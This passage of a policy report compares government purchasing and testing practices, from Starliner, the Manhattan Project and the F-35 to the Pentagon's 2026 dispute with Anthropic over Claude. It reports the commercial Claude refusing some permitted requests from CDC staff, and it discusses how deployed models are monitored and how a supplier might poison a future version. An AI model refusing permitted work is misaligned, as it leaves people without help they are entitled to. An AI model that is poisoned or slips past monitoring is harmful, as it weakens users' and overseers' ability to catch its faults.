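NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011 and then had to buy seats on Russian Soyuz spacecraft, at up to $90 million each. In 2014 it gave fixed-price contracts to SpaceX and Boeing to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. The companies would own their spacecraft and NASA would buy flights. NASA's internal auditors set out the results in two reviews, NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* and NASA OIG's *Unlocking the Future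 Space Economy Through NASA’s Commercial Crew and Cargo Transportation*:

| | SpaceX Crew Dragon | Boeing Starliner |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value in 2014 | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Promised date | 2017 | 2017 |
| Certified to carry astronauts | 2020 | 2027 at the earliest |
| Crewed flights by June 2026 | 12 since certification | 1 test flight |

SpaceX was three years late and Boeing will be at least ten years late, although Boeing's contract was worth 60% more. The two contracts have since grown to more than $8 billion in total. Some of the increase presumably paid for extra Dragon flights, since SpaceX's original contract covered six.

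In 2019 the auditors questioned $187 million that NASA had added to Boeing's fixed price to speed the company up, which they considered unnecessary. They also estimated the price of a Starliner seat at $90 million, almost double SpaceX's, as WKYC reported. NASA had paid the same amount for the most expensive Russian seats, which the new spacecraft were supposed to replace.

Even so, Boeing has paid for much of its failure. It has lost more than $2 billion on the contract, according to New Space Economy. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, NASA would have had to cover those costs, except any its auditors disallowed.

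### The Starliner test flight

Starliner first carried astronauts on 5 June 2024, when Suni Williams and Butch Wilmore left for a planned stay of eight to 14 days on the International Space Station. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed and the spacecraft could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. NASA later returned Starliner to Earth without a crew, and the astronauts came back on a Dragon in March 2025.

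The capsule returned without a crew. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the 312-page report by NASA's investigators, who found that another thruster, in the capsule itself, had failed on the way down. That left a single thruster for one direction of control. If it had failed too, any crew on board would have died.

The thrusters were a known problem. Tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had shown that they might get hotter than the conditions for which Boeing had qualified them, and thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights. Engineers treated the symptoms or accepted the failures as unexplained, and NASA agreed to fly a crew without resolving the heating problem. The investigators named three root causes:

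- NASA took a "hands-off approach" in the early years and did not learn enough about the spacecraft to judge it.
- Boeing did not properly check during design how the parts would work together, so the thrusters ran outside their tested limits.
- NASA's crew programme wanted two successful suppliers, and accepted more risk to keep the second.

The contract contributed directly to NASA's ignorance. NASA had agreed to buy a transport service, and it treated a spacecraft still in development much as an airline passenger treats an aeroplane. Under the programme's agreements, NASA's teams "were prohibited from providing feedback during key design phases", according to a passage of the investigators' report printed by Behind the Black, a space blog that disputes the report's conclusion.

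NASA OIG found that, before the crewed flight, the agency did not use even the limited rights it had to data from Boeing's flight simulator, so it never fully analysed failures in the simulations. The auditors blame overconfidence, given Boeing's long experience in space and its use of parts that had flown before.

Schedule pressure made matters worse. For 41 months of the five years before the crewed flight, the programme had a launch planned within the next six months. A team that always expects to launch soon will find it hard to justify a long redesign. Some of those involved also felt that NASA had to prove the spacecraft unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe.

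NASA accepted the findings on 19 February 2026. It admitted that the goal of having two suppliers had influenced engineering decisions, and it put the flight in its most serious class of mishap, which also includes the Challenger and Columbia shuttle losses. NASA took 21 months to classify the flight this way, and the auditors believe the wait delayed important reviews. NASA had already cut its order from Boeing. The next Starliner will carry only cargo, and three crewed flights will follow, with an option for two more.

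### Same contract form, opposite results

SpaceX and Boeing had the same customer, the same kind of contract and the same promised date, so the fixed price alone cannot explain why SpaceX succeeded and Boeing failed. NASA's hands-off role cannot explain the difference either, because NASA bought both spacecraft as services. Boeing failed despite receiving more money.

A better explanation is that, under NASA's approach, the outcome depended on each company's own engineering. When SpaceX signed the crew contract, it had already learned a good deal from flying a cargo version of Dragon to the station since 2012. Boeing had proven parts but had not flown them together as a Starliner, and its failures came largely from how those parts interacted. The A-12's builders had even less experience to draw on. This pattern fits GAO's advice to start with mature technology and suggests that a fixed price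 is most dangerous when nobody has yet built anything close to the finished product, though three projects are too few to prove it.

In both the A-12 and Starliner programmes, the type of contract put most of the overrun on the supplier, at least on paper, and gave the supplier reasons to be optimistic. The Navy had detailed monthly cost reports on the A-12 and ignored them, whereas NASA knew too little about Starliner's design and did not ask for all the information it was entitled to see.

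A government can keep a fixed price and still insist on seeing the work. *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) reports that NASA accepted all the auditors' recommendations, including that the agency get access to the companies' simulator tests of hardware and software changes, and that it delay payments to Boeing until it has certified Starliner. The auditors had questioned $127.9 million that NASA paid towards Boeing flights that might never take place.

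## Parallel development, early production and testing

A government can sometimes speed up a programme by spending more money or accepting more risk. In parallel development, it funds several technical approaches at once and uses whichever works. In concurrency, it starts production before engineers have finished designing and testing, and pays later to fix the mistakes. It can also run fewer tests or combine them, but then it risks losing more when one fails. American programmes have tried all three methods, and the results depended heavily on what they were building.

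### Two bombs at once

In 1942 nobody knew which material would make a working atomic bomb. One candidate was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Because it is chemically identical to the rest, separating it would take enormous plants, but the bomb would be simple, with a gun barrel that fires one piece of uranium into another. The other candidate was plutonium, which a reactor makes out of ordinary uranium. Chemists could extract it far more cheaply, but a plutonium bomb proved much harder to design.

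The Manhattan Project pursued both materials, and it tried several ways of separating uranium. At the electromagnetic plant, magnets bent the paths of lighter atoms more sharply than those of heavier ones. At the gaseous diffusion plant, pumps forced uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules got through slightly more often. A thermal diffusion plant, added late, used a difference in temperature to do the first part of the job. Ord gives the share of the project's cost that went on each plant:

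| Plant | Material | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Uranium-235 | 26% |
| Electromagnetic | Uranium-235 | 24% |
| Thermal diffusion | Uranium-235 | 1% |
| Hanford reactors and chemical works | Plutonium | 20% |
| Test plant at Oak Ridge | Plutonium | 1% |
| Heavy water plants | For reactors | 1% |

The project finished its first uranium bomb and its first plutonium bomb within three days of each other. Ord attributes this to a strict timetable and a willingness to spend whatever was needed to meet it.

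The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs, but it provided a fallback if plutonium failed. In 1944, scientists found that plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity, plutonium-240, which would start the chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb and make it fizzle. Plutonium bombs therefore had to use implosion, which Ord considers exceptionally difficult. If implosion had failed, the uranium bomb would have been the only one. Ord also suspects that scientists might have abandoned plutonium altogether if they had foreseen the impurity from the start.

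The project abandoned one good idea when it ran into practical trouble with centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it. After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union got them working with fairly minor changes, and they turned out to be about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord attributes the wartime failure to teams settling on a basic design too early and then only tinkering with it. Centrifuges were probably easier to drop because the project had other methods to rely on.

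### What another route is worth

Suppose a programme has four independent routes to its goal, each with a 40% chance of success. The chance that all four fail is 0.6⁴, or 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. Each added route helps less than the one before. The second raises the chance of success from 40% to 64%, but the fourth raises it only from 78% to 87%. If every route costs the same, spending on the fourth therefore raises the chance of success by about a third as much as spending on the second.

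Routes are not independent if one problem can stop them all. Suppose all the routes rely on an assumption that has a 20% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, every route fails. If it is right, each route has a 50% chance of success. Each route then has a 40% chance overall, but four together have only a 75% chance, and adding more routes cannot raise this above 80%. A government that paid four AI laboratories to train the same kind of model on the same kind of chip would be in roughly this position.

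The routes to the bomb shared some requirements, since they all started with natural uranium, but their hardest parts were different. Separating uranium mostly required building on a huge scale, while the plutonium bomb depended on solving the physics of implosion. Engineers could therefore learn little about their chances with one from trouble with the other.

Running parallel routes also spreads experts more thinly. If splitting them among four teams cuts each team's chance of success from 40% to 20%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%. That is better than one team's 40%, but much less than the 87% that four teams would have at 40% each. The Manhattan Project partly avoided this problem because much of its work was what Ord calls "grind", which could be done with money and less skilled labour. Scientific work accounted for only 8% of the cost. A programme that depends mainly on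 a few hundred researchers would gain less from running several routes.

### Hanford and the spare fuel channels

Enrico Fermi's team started the world's first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942. General Groves approved the plutonium works at Hanford six weeks later. The Chicago reactor produced about half a watt on its first run, and each Hanford reactor was supposed to produce 250 million watts. A test reactor at Oak Ridge might have exposed problems with the design, but it did not start until November 1943, when DuPont was already building at Hanford.

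The first Hanford reactor started up in late September 1944. Within hours its power began to fall, even as the operators pulled out the control rods to raise it, and the next day the reaction stopped. Some hours later the reactor could run again, but the same thing happened.

John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, recognised the pattern. When uranium splits, some of the fragments are iodine-135, half of which turns into xenon-135 every 6.6 hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons more readily than any other substance then known, so as it built up it absorbed neutrons that the chain reaction needed. After the reaction stopped, the xenon decayed, half of it about every nine hours, until enough neutrons survived for the reactor to start again. This was the reactor poisoning that officials later tried to cut from the Smyth Report. Earlier reactors had run at too low a power for anyone to notice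 the effect.

The remedy was to load more uranium, which would produce more neutrons, and the reactor had room for it. The Chicago physicists had designed it with 1,500 fuel channels arranged roughly in a circle, but DuPont's engineers, who were used to chemical plants that did not perform quite as planned, had insisted on adding another 504 to fill in the corners of the square graphite block. Some of the physicists had thought this a waste of time and money. With fuel in the extra channels, the reactor overcame the xenon, and Hanford sent its first plutonium to Los Alamos in February 1945.

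Without the spare channels, DuPont would have had to rebuild the core of a radioactive reactor and change two others of the same design, which would probably have taken many months. The engineers had allowed a third more capacity than the calculations required in case the calculations were missing something, but they had not predicted xenon.

### Buying the F-35 before testing it

The Pentagon tried concurrency on a far larger scale with the F-35, a stealth fighter made by Lockheed Martin. Development began in October 2001, and the plan was to buy aircraft while test pilots were still finding out how well they flew. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2013) compares the orders with the progress of the flight tests:

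| Fiscal year | US aircraft ordered so far | Cost so far | Flight tests done in time to inform the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 28 | $7.1 billion | under 1% |
| 2010 | 58 | $14.3 billion | 2% |
| 2011 | 90 | $21.3 billion | 9% |
| 2012 | 121 | $27.6 billion | 22% |
| 2016 (planned) | 289 | $57.8 billion | 91% |

When the tests found faults, Lockheed Martin had to refit aircraft it had already built. The programme office expected this to cost about $900 million for the first four annual orders, or $15.5 million for each of 58 American aircraft, adding about 8% to an average price of $195 million. It expected to spend another $827 million on the next six orders. The estimates were unreliable, as GAO had forecast $373 million for the first four orders only nine months earlier, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Retrofits to add $1.7 bln to cost of F-35*.

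The final cost may be a little lower. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018) put the total cost of refitting at $1.4 billion, the lowest estimate since 2012, though all 213 aircraft delivered by then still needed changes. That is about 0.3% of the $406 billion the Pentagon then expected to spend on developing and buying the aircraft, so on those figures alone, concurrency might seem a good bargain.

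Besides making refits necessary, design changes disrupted the factory, and aircraft from the first four orders cost $1.2 billion more to build than agreed. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), concurrency and a lack of technical knowledge were the main reasons the programme's cost and schedule grew so much. The estimated cost rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $396 billion in 2012. Nobody can say how much of that increase came from concurrency, because such an ambitious aircraft would surely have cost more than planned anyway.

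It also didn't save time. The Pentagon finished the original development programme in March 2024, more than a decade late. By 2013 the armed services were spending about $8 billion to keep older aircraft flying and buy others to fill the gap.

Concurrency suited Hanford better than the F-35 for two reasons. First, DuPont was building only three large reactors, so a design fault would have had to be fixed three times, whereas a fault in the F-35 had to be fixed on every aircraft already built. Second, Hanford's engineers could guard against many unforeseen problems with one simple measure, extra fuel channels. No single measure could do the same for a fighter, because its faults may lie in the software, the structure or the pilot's helmet, and spare capacity in one does not help with another.

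The Pentagon has since repeated the mistake with an upgrade to the F-35's computers and sensors. Lockheed Martin delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all late, by an average of 238 days, mainly because the upgrade was not ready. In June 2026 Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars* (2026) reported that the Marines had received six aircraft with no radar because the new radar was behind schedule. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that F-35s could perform at least one of their missions only 44% of the time in fiscal 2025, down from 67% four years earlier. Air Force officials blamed part of the latest fall on scarce parts, corrosion and new jets with unfinished software.

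### Flying the whole Saturn V at once

The Saturn V rocket, which took astronauts to the Moon, had three stages that fired one after another. The cautious way to test such a rocket is to fly the bottom stage first with dummy stages on top, then replace the dummies with working stages one at a time. Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers preferred this method and had used it on an earlier Saturn. But in late 1963 George Mueller, the new head of NASA's crewed flights, ordered "all-up" testing, in which the first Saturn V would fly with all three stages working and a spacecraft on top.

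All-up testing was less reckless than it sounds, because it can save flights. Suppose that a three-stage rocket is being tested, that any failure ends the flight, and that engineers can then find and fix the fault. If no stage fails, all-up testing takes one flight and step-by-step testing takes three. If every stage fails once, they take four and six. All-up testing saves two flights however many stages fail. The drawback is that an early failure destroys expensive working stages, where step-by-step testing would have lost only dummies. All-up testing also works badly if several things go wrong together and engineers can't tell them apart.

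The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly on 9 November 1967. The second, in April 1968, shook violently, lost two of its five second-stage engines and failed to restart its third stage. Neither carried a crew. Engineers worked out the causes from flight data and further ground tests, and NASA put astronauts on the third flight, which went around the Moon that December. The sixth Saturn V carried the first crew to land there, in July 1969. Von Braun later admitted that without all-up testing the landing could not have come so early.

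NASA still checked the stages before all-up testing by firing them on test stands, so the flights mainly tested how the stages worked together. Boeing's Starliner later had problems with this kind of interaction between parts.

### The Apollo fire

Apollo's fatal accident was a cabin fire during a ground test, which killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee on 27 January 1967. They were rehearsing a countdown in their spacecraft, on top of a smaller Saturn rocket. The rocket had no fuel in it, so NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, and the rescue teams were not standing by.

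The spacecraft used pure oxygen because equipment for a mixture of gases would have been heavier and more complicated. In space, the cabin would hold oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure, which is a moderate fire risk. For the rehearsal, technicians filled it with oxygen to slightly above outside pressure, so it contained more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of ordinary air. In those conditions, materials that normally smoulder burn fiercely. NASA had used pure oxygen in the earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft without a fire, which probably made people less worried than they should have been.

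In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, the Apollo programme director, led a review of North American Aviation, which was building the spacecraft and the Saturn V's second stage. He found both projects late and over budget, with poor workmanship and weak management, and told the company's president so in December. The findings became a scandal after the Apollo 1 fire, when senators learned of the review and NASA's leaders seemed unsure what they were being asked about.

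The Phillips review warned about quality but did not identify the danger of oxygen in the cabin. The crew came closer to identifying the fire risk in August 1966, when they complained about the amount of flammable material in the spacecraft, such as nylon netting and Velcro. Joseph Shea, who managed the spacecraft programme, ordered it removed, but much of it was still there the following January. North American had also delivered the spacecraft with more than 100 significant engineering changes still to make, and hundreds more followed, so the crew were rehearsing in a spacecraft that was still being altered.

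NASA's review board reported in April 1967 that it could not identify the exact source of the Apollo 1 fire, but thought an electrical arc in damaged or poorly protected wiring was the most likely cause. It criticised the use of pure oxygen in the cabin, the flammable materials, the design and workmanship of the spacecraft, and the lack of preparation for an emergency. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure from the fire held it shut, and even in ideal conditions the crew would have needed at least 90 seconds to get out.

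Engineers replaced the hatch with one that opened outwards in seconds, removed most of the flammable material and filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen for launch. They also set fire to full-size mock-ups to see how flames spread. If they had done this test earlier, it could have exposed the danger before anyone died.

No Apollo crew flew until 11 October 1968, more than 20 months after the Apollo 1 fire. The Moon landing was probably delayed by much less than that, because other parts of the programme were also late. The lunar lander, for example, did not make its first uncrewed flight until January 1968.

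### The Pentagon's independent test office

NASA largely judged its own tests, but Congress decided that someone outside the programme should check tests of weapons. In 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam, it created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in the Pentagon. Three years later it put the office in charge of live-fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle or aircraft to see whether its crew would survive.

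The armed services still run most of the tests. DOT&E checks that each test is realistic and well designed, that the service carries it out properly and that the data support the conclusions. It reports to the defence secretary and Congress before a major weapon goes into full production. It can't block production, so much of its influence comes from embarrassing a service that has cut corners. William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, called it "the hammer" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025).

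In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered deep cuts to the office. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to a letter from two Democrats in Congress, Warren and Norcross (2026). Other counts put the original figure at about 90, so the office lost between half and three quarters of its staff. It also lost its 100 to 200 contractors, many of them specialists. By January 2026 its civilian posts had risen to 45.

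Hegseth argued that much of the office's work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year. The Pentagon said the change would show more trust in the armed services, which have their own testers. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, valued the office but found it "burdensome" and thought scaling back some of its work might make sense.

Critics expected faults to reach troops. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, predicted that it would "unquestionably fail" and summed up the appeal of the cuts as "No testers, no failures". Citing unnamed sources, Albon (2025) reported in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* that the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile shield, had helped to trigger the cuts. Hegseth gave other reasons in his memo.

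### What has happened since the cuts

The clearest measured change is the drop in the number of programmes the office watches, which fell from 265 to 173 in a single year after staying between 237 and 266 since fiscal 2021, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. The office no longer watches the Army's new rifle, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste.

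Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know well. Ending the contracts also cut them off from test data for about two months, and losing secure rooms made it harder to oversee classified weapons.

The Pentagon's fastest programmes get the least oversight. In February 2026 the office was watching only 15 of about 110 programmes on the fast route to new weapons, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them. Staff worried that the services might choose this route to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require. Hegseth acknowledged the trade-off in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is that waiting years for a better weapon also endangers troops, but a weapon that arrives early and fails in battle increases operational risk too.

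In *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, Scanlon (2026) points out that GAO found a greater risk of faulty weapons but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. This is only mildly reassuring, because one year is short compared with the time it takes to develop a weapon, and an office that watches fewer tests will document fewer faults. The benefits are just as uncertain. There is no official figure for any time saved, and by May 2026 the Pentagon had not submitted a report Congress had demanded on how the cuts affected testing.

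The public can now see less of the office's work. It sent Congress its latest annual report in March 2026, but by the end of July it had taken all its reports off its public web pages. An official said adversaries could use AI to build a detailed picture of American weaknesses from the reports (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). That is a real concern, but removing old reports does little to protect secrets that foreign governments have had years to copy. POGO found that the files were still available in August to anyone with the direct links.

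The Pentagon could speed up testing without giving up the independent check. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers when officials first plan a programme, testing repeatedly in small rounds, and using detailed computer models to find some faults before anyone builds the hardware. Testers who join early can ask for changes while only the drawings need altering, rather than after aircraft have been built and need refitting. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted five, but Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet addressed any of them.

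## Buying AI that companies developed for other customers

A government that buys a commercial AI model is usually too late to change its design, because the company has already trained the model and sold it to other customers. But the government gets a working product quickly. American defence and intelligence agencies were using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, the year after its public release, whereas a major new weapon takes about 12 years to reach its users.

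A government that buys AI developed for other customers depends on the supplier for new versions and for much of what anyone knows about the model's faults. It also gets safety measures designed for other users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's requests. Anthropic and its partners had to adjust the service, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The model probably refused because disease researchers and would-be terrorists can ask similar questions.

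### The route onto a classified network

The Pentagon can skip most of its standard purchasing rules by signing an "other transaction", a kind of agreement that Congress exempted from them. The two sides negotiate almost everything, including who owns the results and what the government may audit. If the Pentagon held a competition for a prototype and the prototype works, it can order the finished product without a second competition. Anthropic's agreement of July 2025, worth up to $200 million over two years, was an other transaction. These agreements don't come with the ready-made clauses on disputes and termination found in standard contracts, so they cover those matters only if the negotiators thought to include them.

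The Pentagon can also get a model through a contractor. Since March 2025 it has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, on platforms that belong to Anthropic's partners. The partners agree to Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with Claude.

Neither route avoids the security checks. Anthropic waited 18 months for its Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 officials approved Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work in the cloud, but using it on a classified network requires a separate Authorization to Operate. While it waited, Anthropic could earn money from other customers, which a firm that sells only to the Pentagon can't do.

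Before a new version of Claude goes into use, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host it run their own tests. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with what people would say. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. This account comes from Anthropic's head of public sector, but the government did not dispute it in court and relied on part of it.

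### Who watches the model

Once the Pentagon has installed Claude on its systems, Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the government version, has only a monitor that gives prompts a risk score but can't stop anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Only the Pentagon and its contractors can notice misuse of the model or mistakes it makes.

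Testing before installation can't replace this monitoring. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in every 100,000 prompts, testers who try 10,000 prompts have about a 10% chance of seeing it. If a million people then each enter ten prompts a day, the mistake will happen about 100 times a day.

One advantage of buying a commercial model is that many other customers also find its faults, and the developer can pass on what they report. This helps less with faults that appear only in military work. An intelligence analyst may not be allowed to show a strange answer to the engineers who could explain it, much as security rules at Oak Ridge kept physicists' knowledge from the plant's workers. Faults are also slow to fix because Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon then has to test and approve.

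### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026). He ordered officials to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models ready for use within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". The order covers all levels of the armed forces. One of the strategy's seven leading projects is GenAI.mil, which offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. Another is to develop AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

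Thirty days is less than half the average time the Pentagon's security agency takes to authorise a contractor's classified system. To shorten the process, Hegseth wants offices to accept one another's security approvals, which should save time when the model and its use are the same. Sharing approvals would be riskier if one office approved a model for drafting letters and another then used it to choose targets.

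The strategy treats many rules as obstacles. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. An official who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting a model to behave as people intend. One argument for speed is that newer models are often more reliable as well as more capable, and a rival may already be using them. The balance of risks surely differs between a program that summarises documents and one that helps aim weapons, but the 30-day deadline is the same for both.

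The strategy's treatment of testing is brief and somewhat unclear. Hegseth included "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating blockers. He seems to have seen testing itself as a cause of delay, because the sentence goes on to mention "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though he might have meant that something was blocking the tests. He wanted soldiers to try new systems in the field and report back within days. The public text sets no minimum standard of reliability. It requires officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and to develop benchmarks for whether a model is "objective".

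Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". They had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

### Two limits on use

The Pentagon had asked Anthropic for such a clause in autumn 2025, while they were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic's terms for military customers already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

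Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The company also believed AI had made forms of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address". Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier.

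Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". On this view, the law already sets the limits, and a supplier that adds its own is taking decisions that belong to elected leaders and the officials they appoint. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders expected the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception. If they did mean that, his objection is understandable, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to call back. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Both accounts could be true, because a customer may see an offer to consider exceptions as a veto even if the supplier means to be flexible.

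An Anthropic executive also worried the Pentagon by asking a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

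On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or force it to provide Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

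Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on a new contract. The Pentagon nevertheless told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The deal apparently included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. He was not a neutral judge, because he had just lost the business to a rival. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Under the January strategy, those suppliers' contracts should all now contain the lawful-use clause, so any further protection would have to come from the technology or the law.

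### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon used two different laws to label Anthropic, and the company had to challenge them in separate courts:

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on military computer systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
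| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the label and the wider bans were unlawful | 25 September: the label was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin also ruled on Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban. It also dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many other technology suppliers could try the same thing, and that the Pentagon tests each new version and had no specific reason to suspect sabotage.

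In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Its definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic can't interfere with a model it can't access, but Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". It will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves.

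Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive acts because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". Otherwise, she said, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

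The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, but they disagree about why the government acted. Lin had more evidence of retaliation, since her case included the public announcements of 27 February as well as the formal label. But the appeals court was right that the Pentagon's disagreement over a contract term was real and began before most of the public argument.

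On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but other agencies and customers can still use it.

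### The dispute as a purchase

As a procurement matter, the dispute began when the Pentagon changed its requirements after buying the product. It had used Claude for well over a year under terms that contained both limits, and the court found no sign that the Pentagon had considered Anthropic a supply chain risk before the end of February 2026. A customer is entitled to change its requirements and a supplier to refuse them, and the customer then normally buys from someone else. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so.

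The Pentagon argued for going further on the grounds that cancelling its own agreements would leave Claude inside products it bought from other contractors. Lin replied that ordinary purchasing rules also restrict subcontractors, and that nobody had explained why those rules weren't enough. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. Avoiding delay is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't explain why he needed to stop contractors using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

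The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC* that a company able to withhold or change a critical technology creates an operational risk whatever its intentions. The argument is sound, but it applies to every supplier of frontier models, including those that accept the lawful-use clause. Any of them could go bankrupt, lose interest in military work or retire a model the Pentagon relies on.

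The January strategy increases this dependence. Its 30-day deadline means the Pentagon has to trust the developer again at every release. If it kept each model for two years, it would need that trust only once in that time and would have longer to check the model. Its main protection against a faulty or poisoned version is its own testing, which the strategy is meant to speed up.

Hegseth's threats also suggest that the Pentagon had no easy substitute. At one meeting, he threatened both to exclude Anthropic as a danger and to compel it to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security. In May, while government lawyers were defending the label in court, the administration was looking for ways to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lin saw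 this contradiction as evidence that the security argument was a pretext. It is also consistent with the Pentagon badly needing the product and disliking having to bargain for it.

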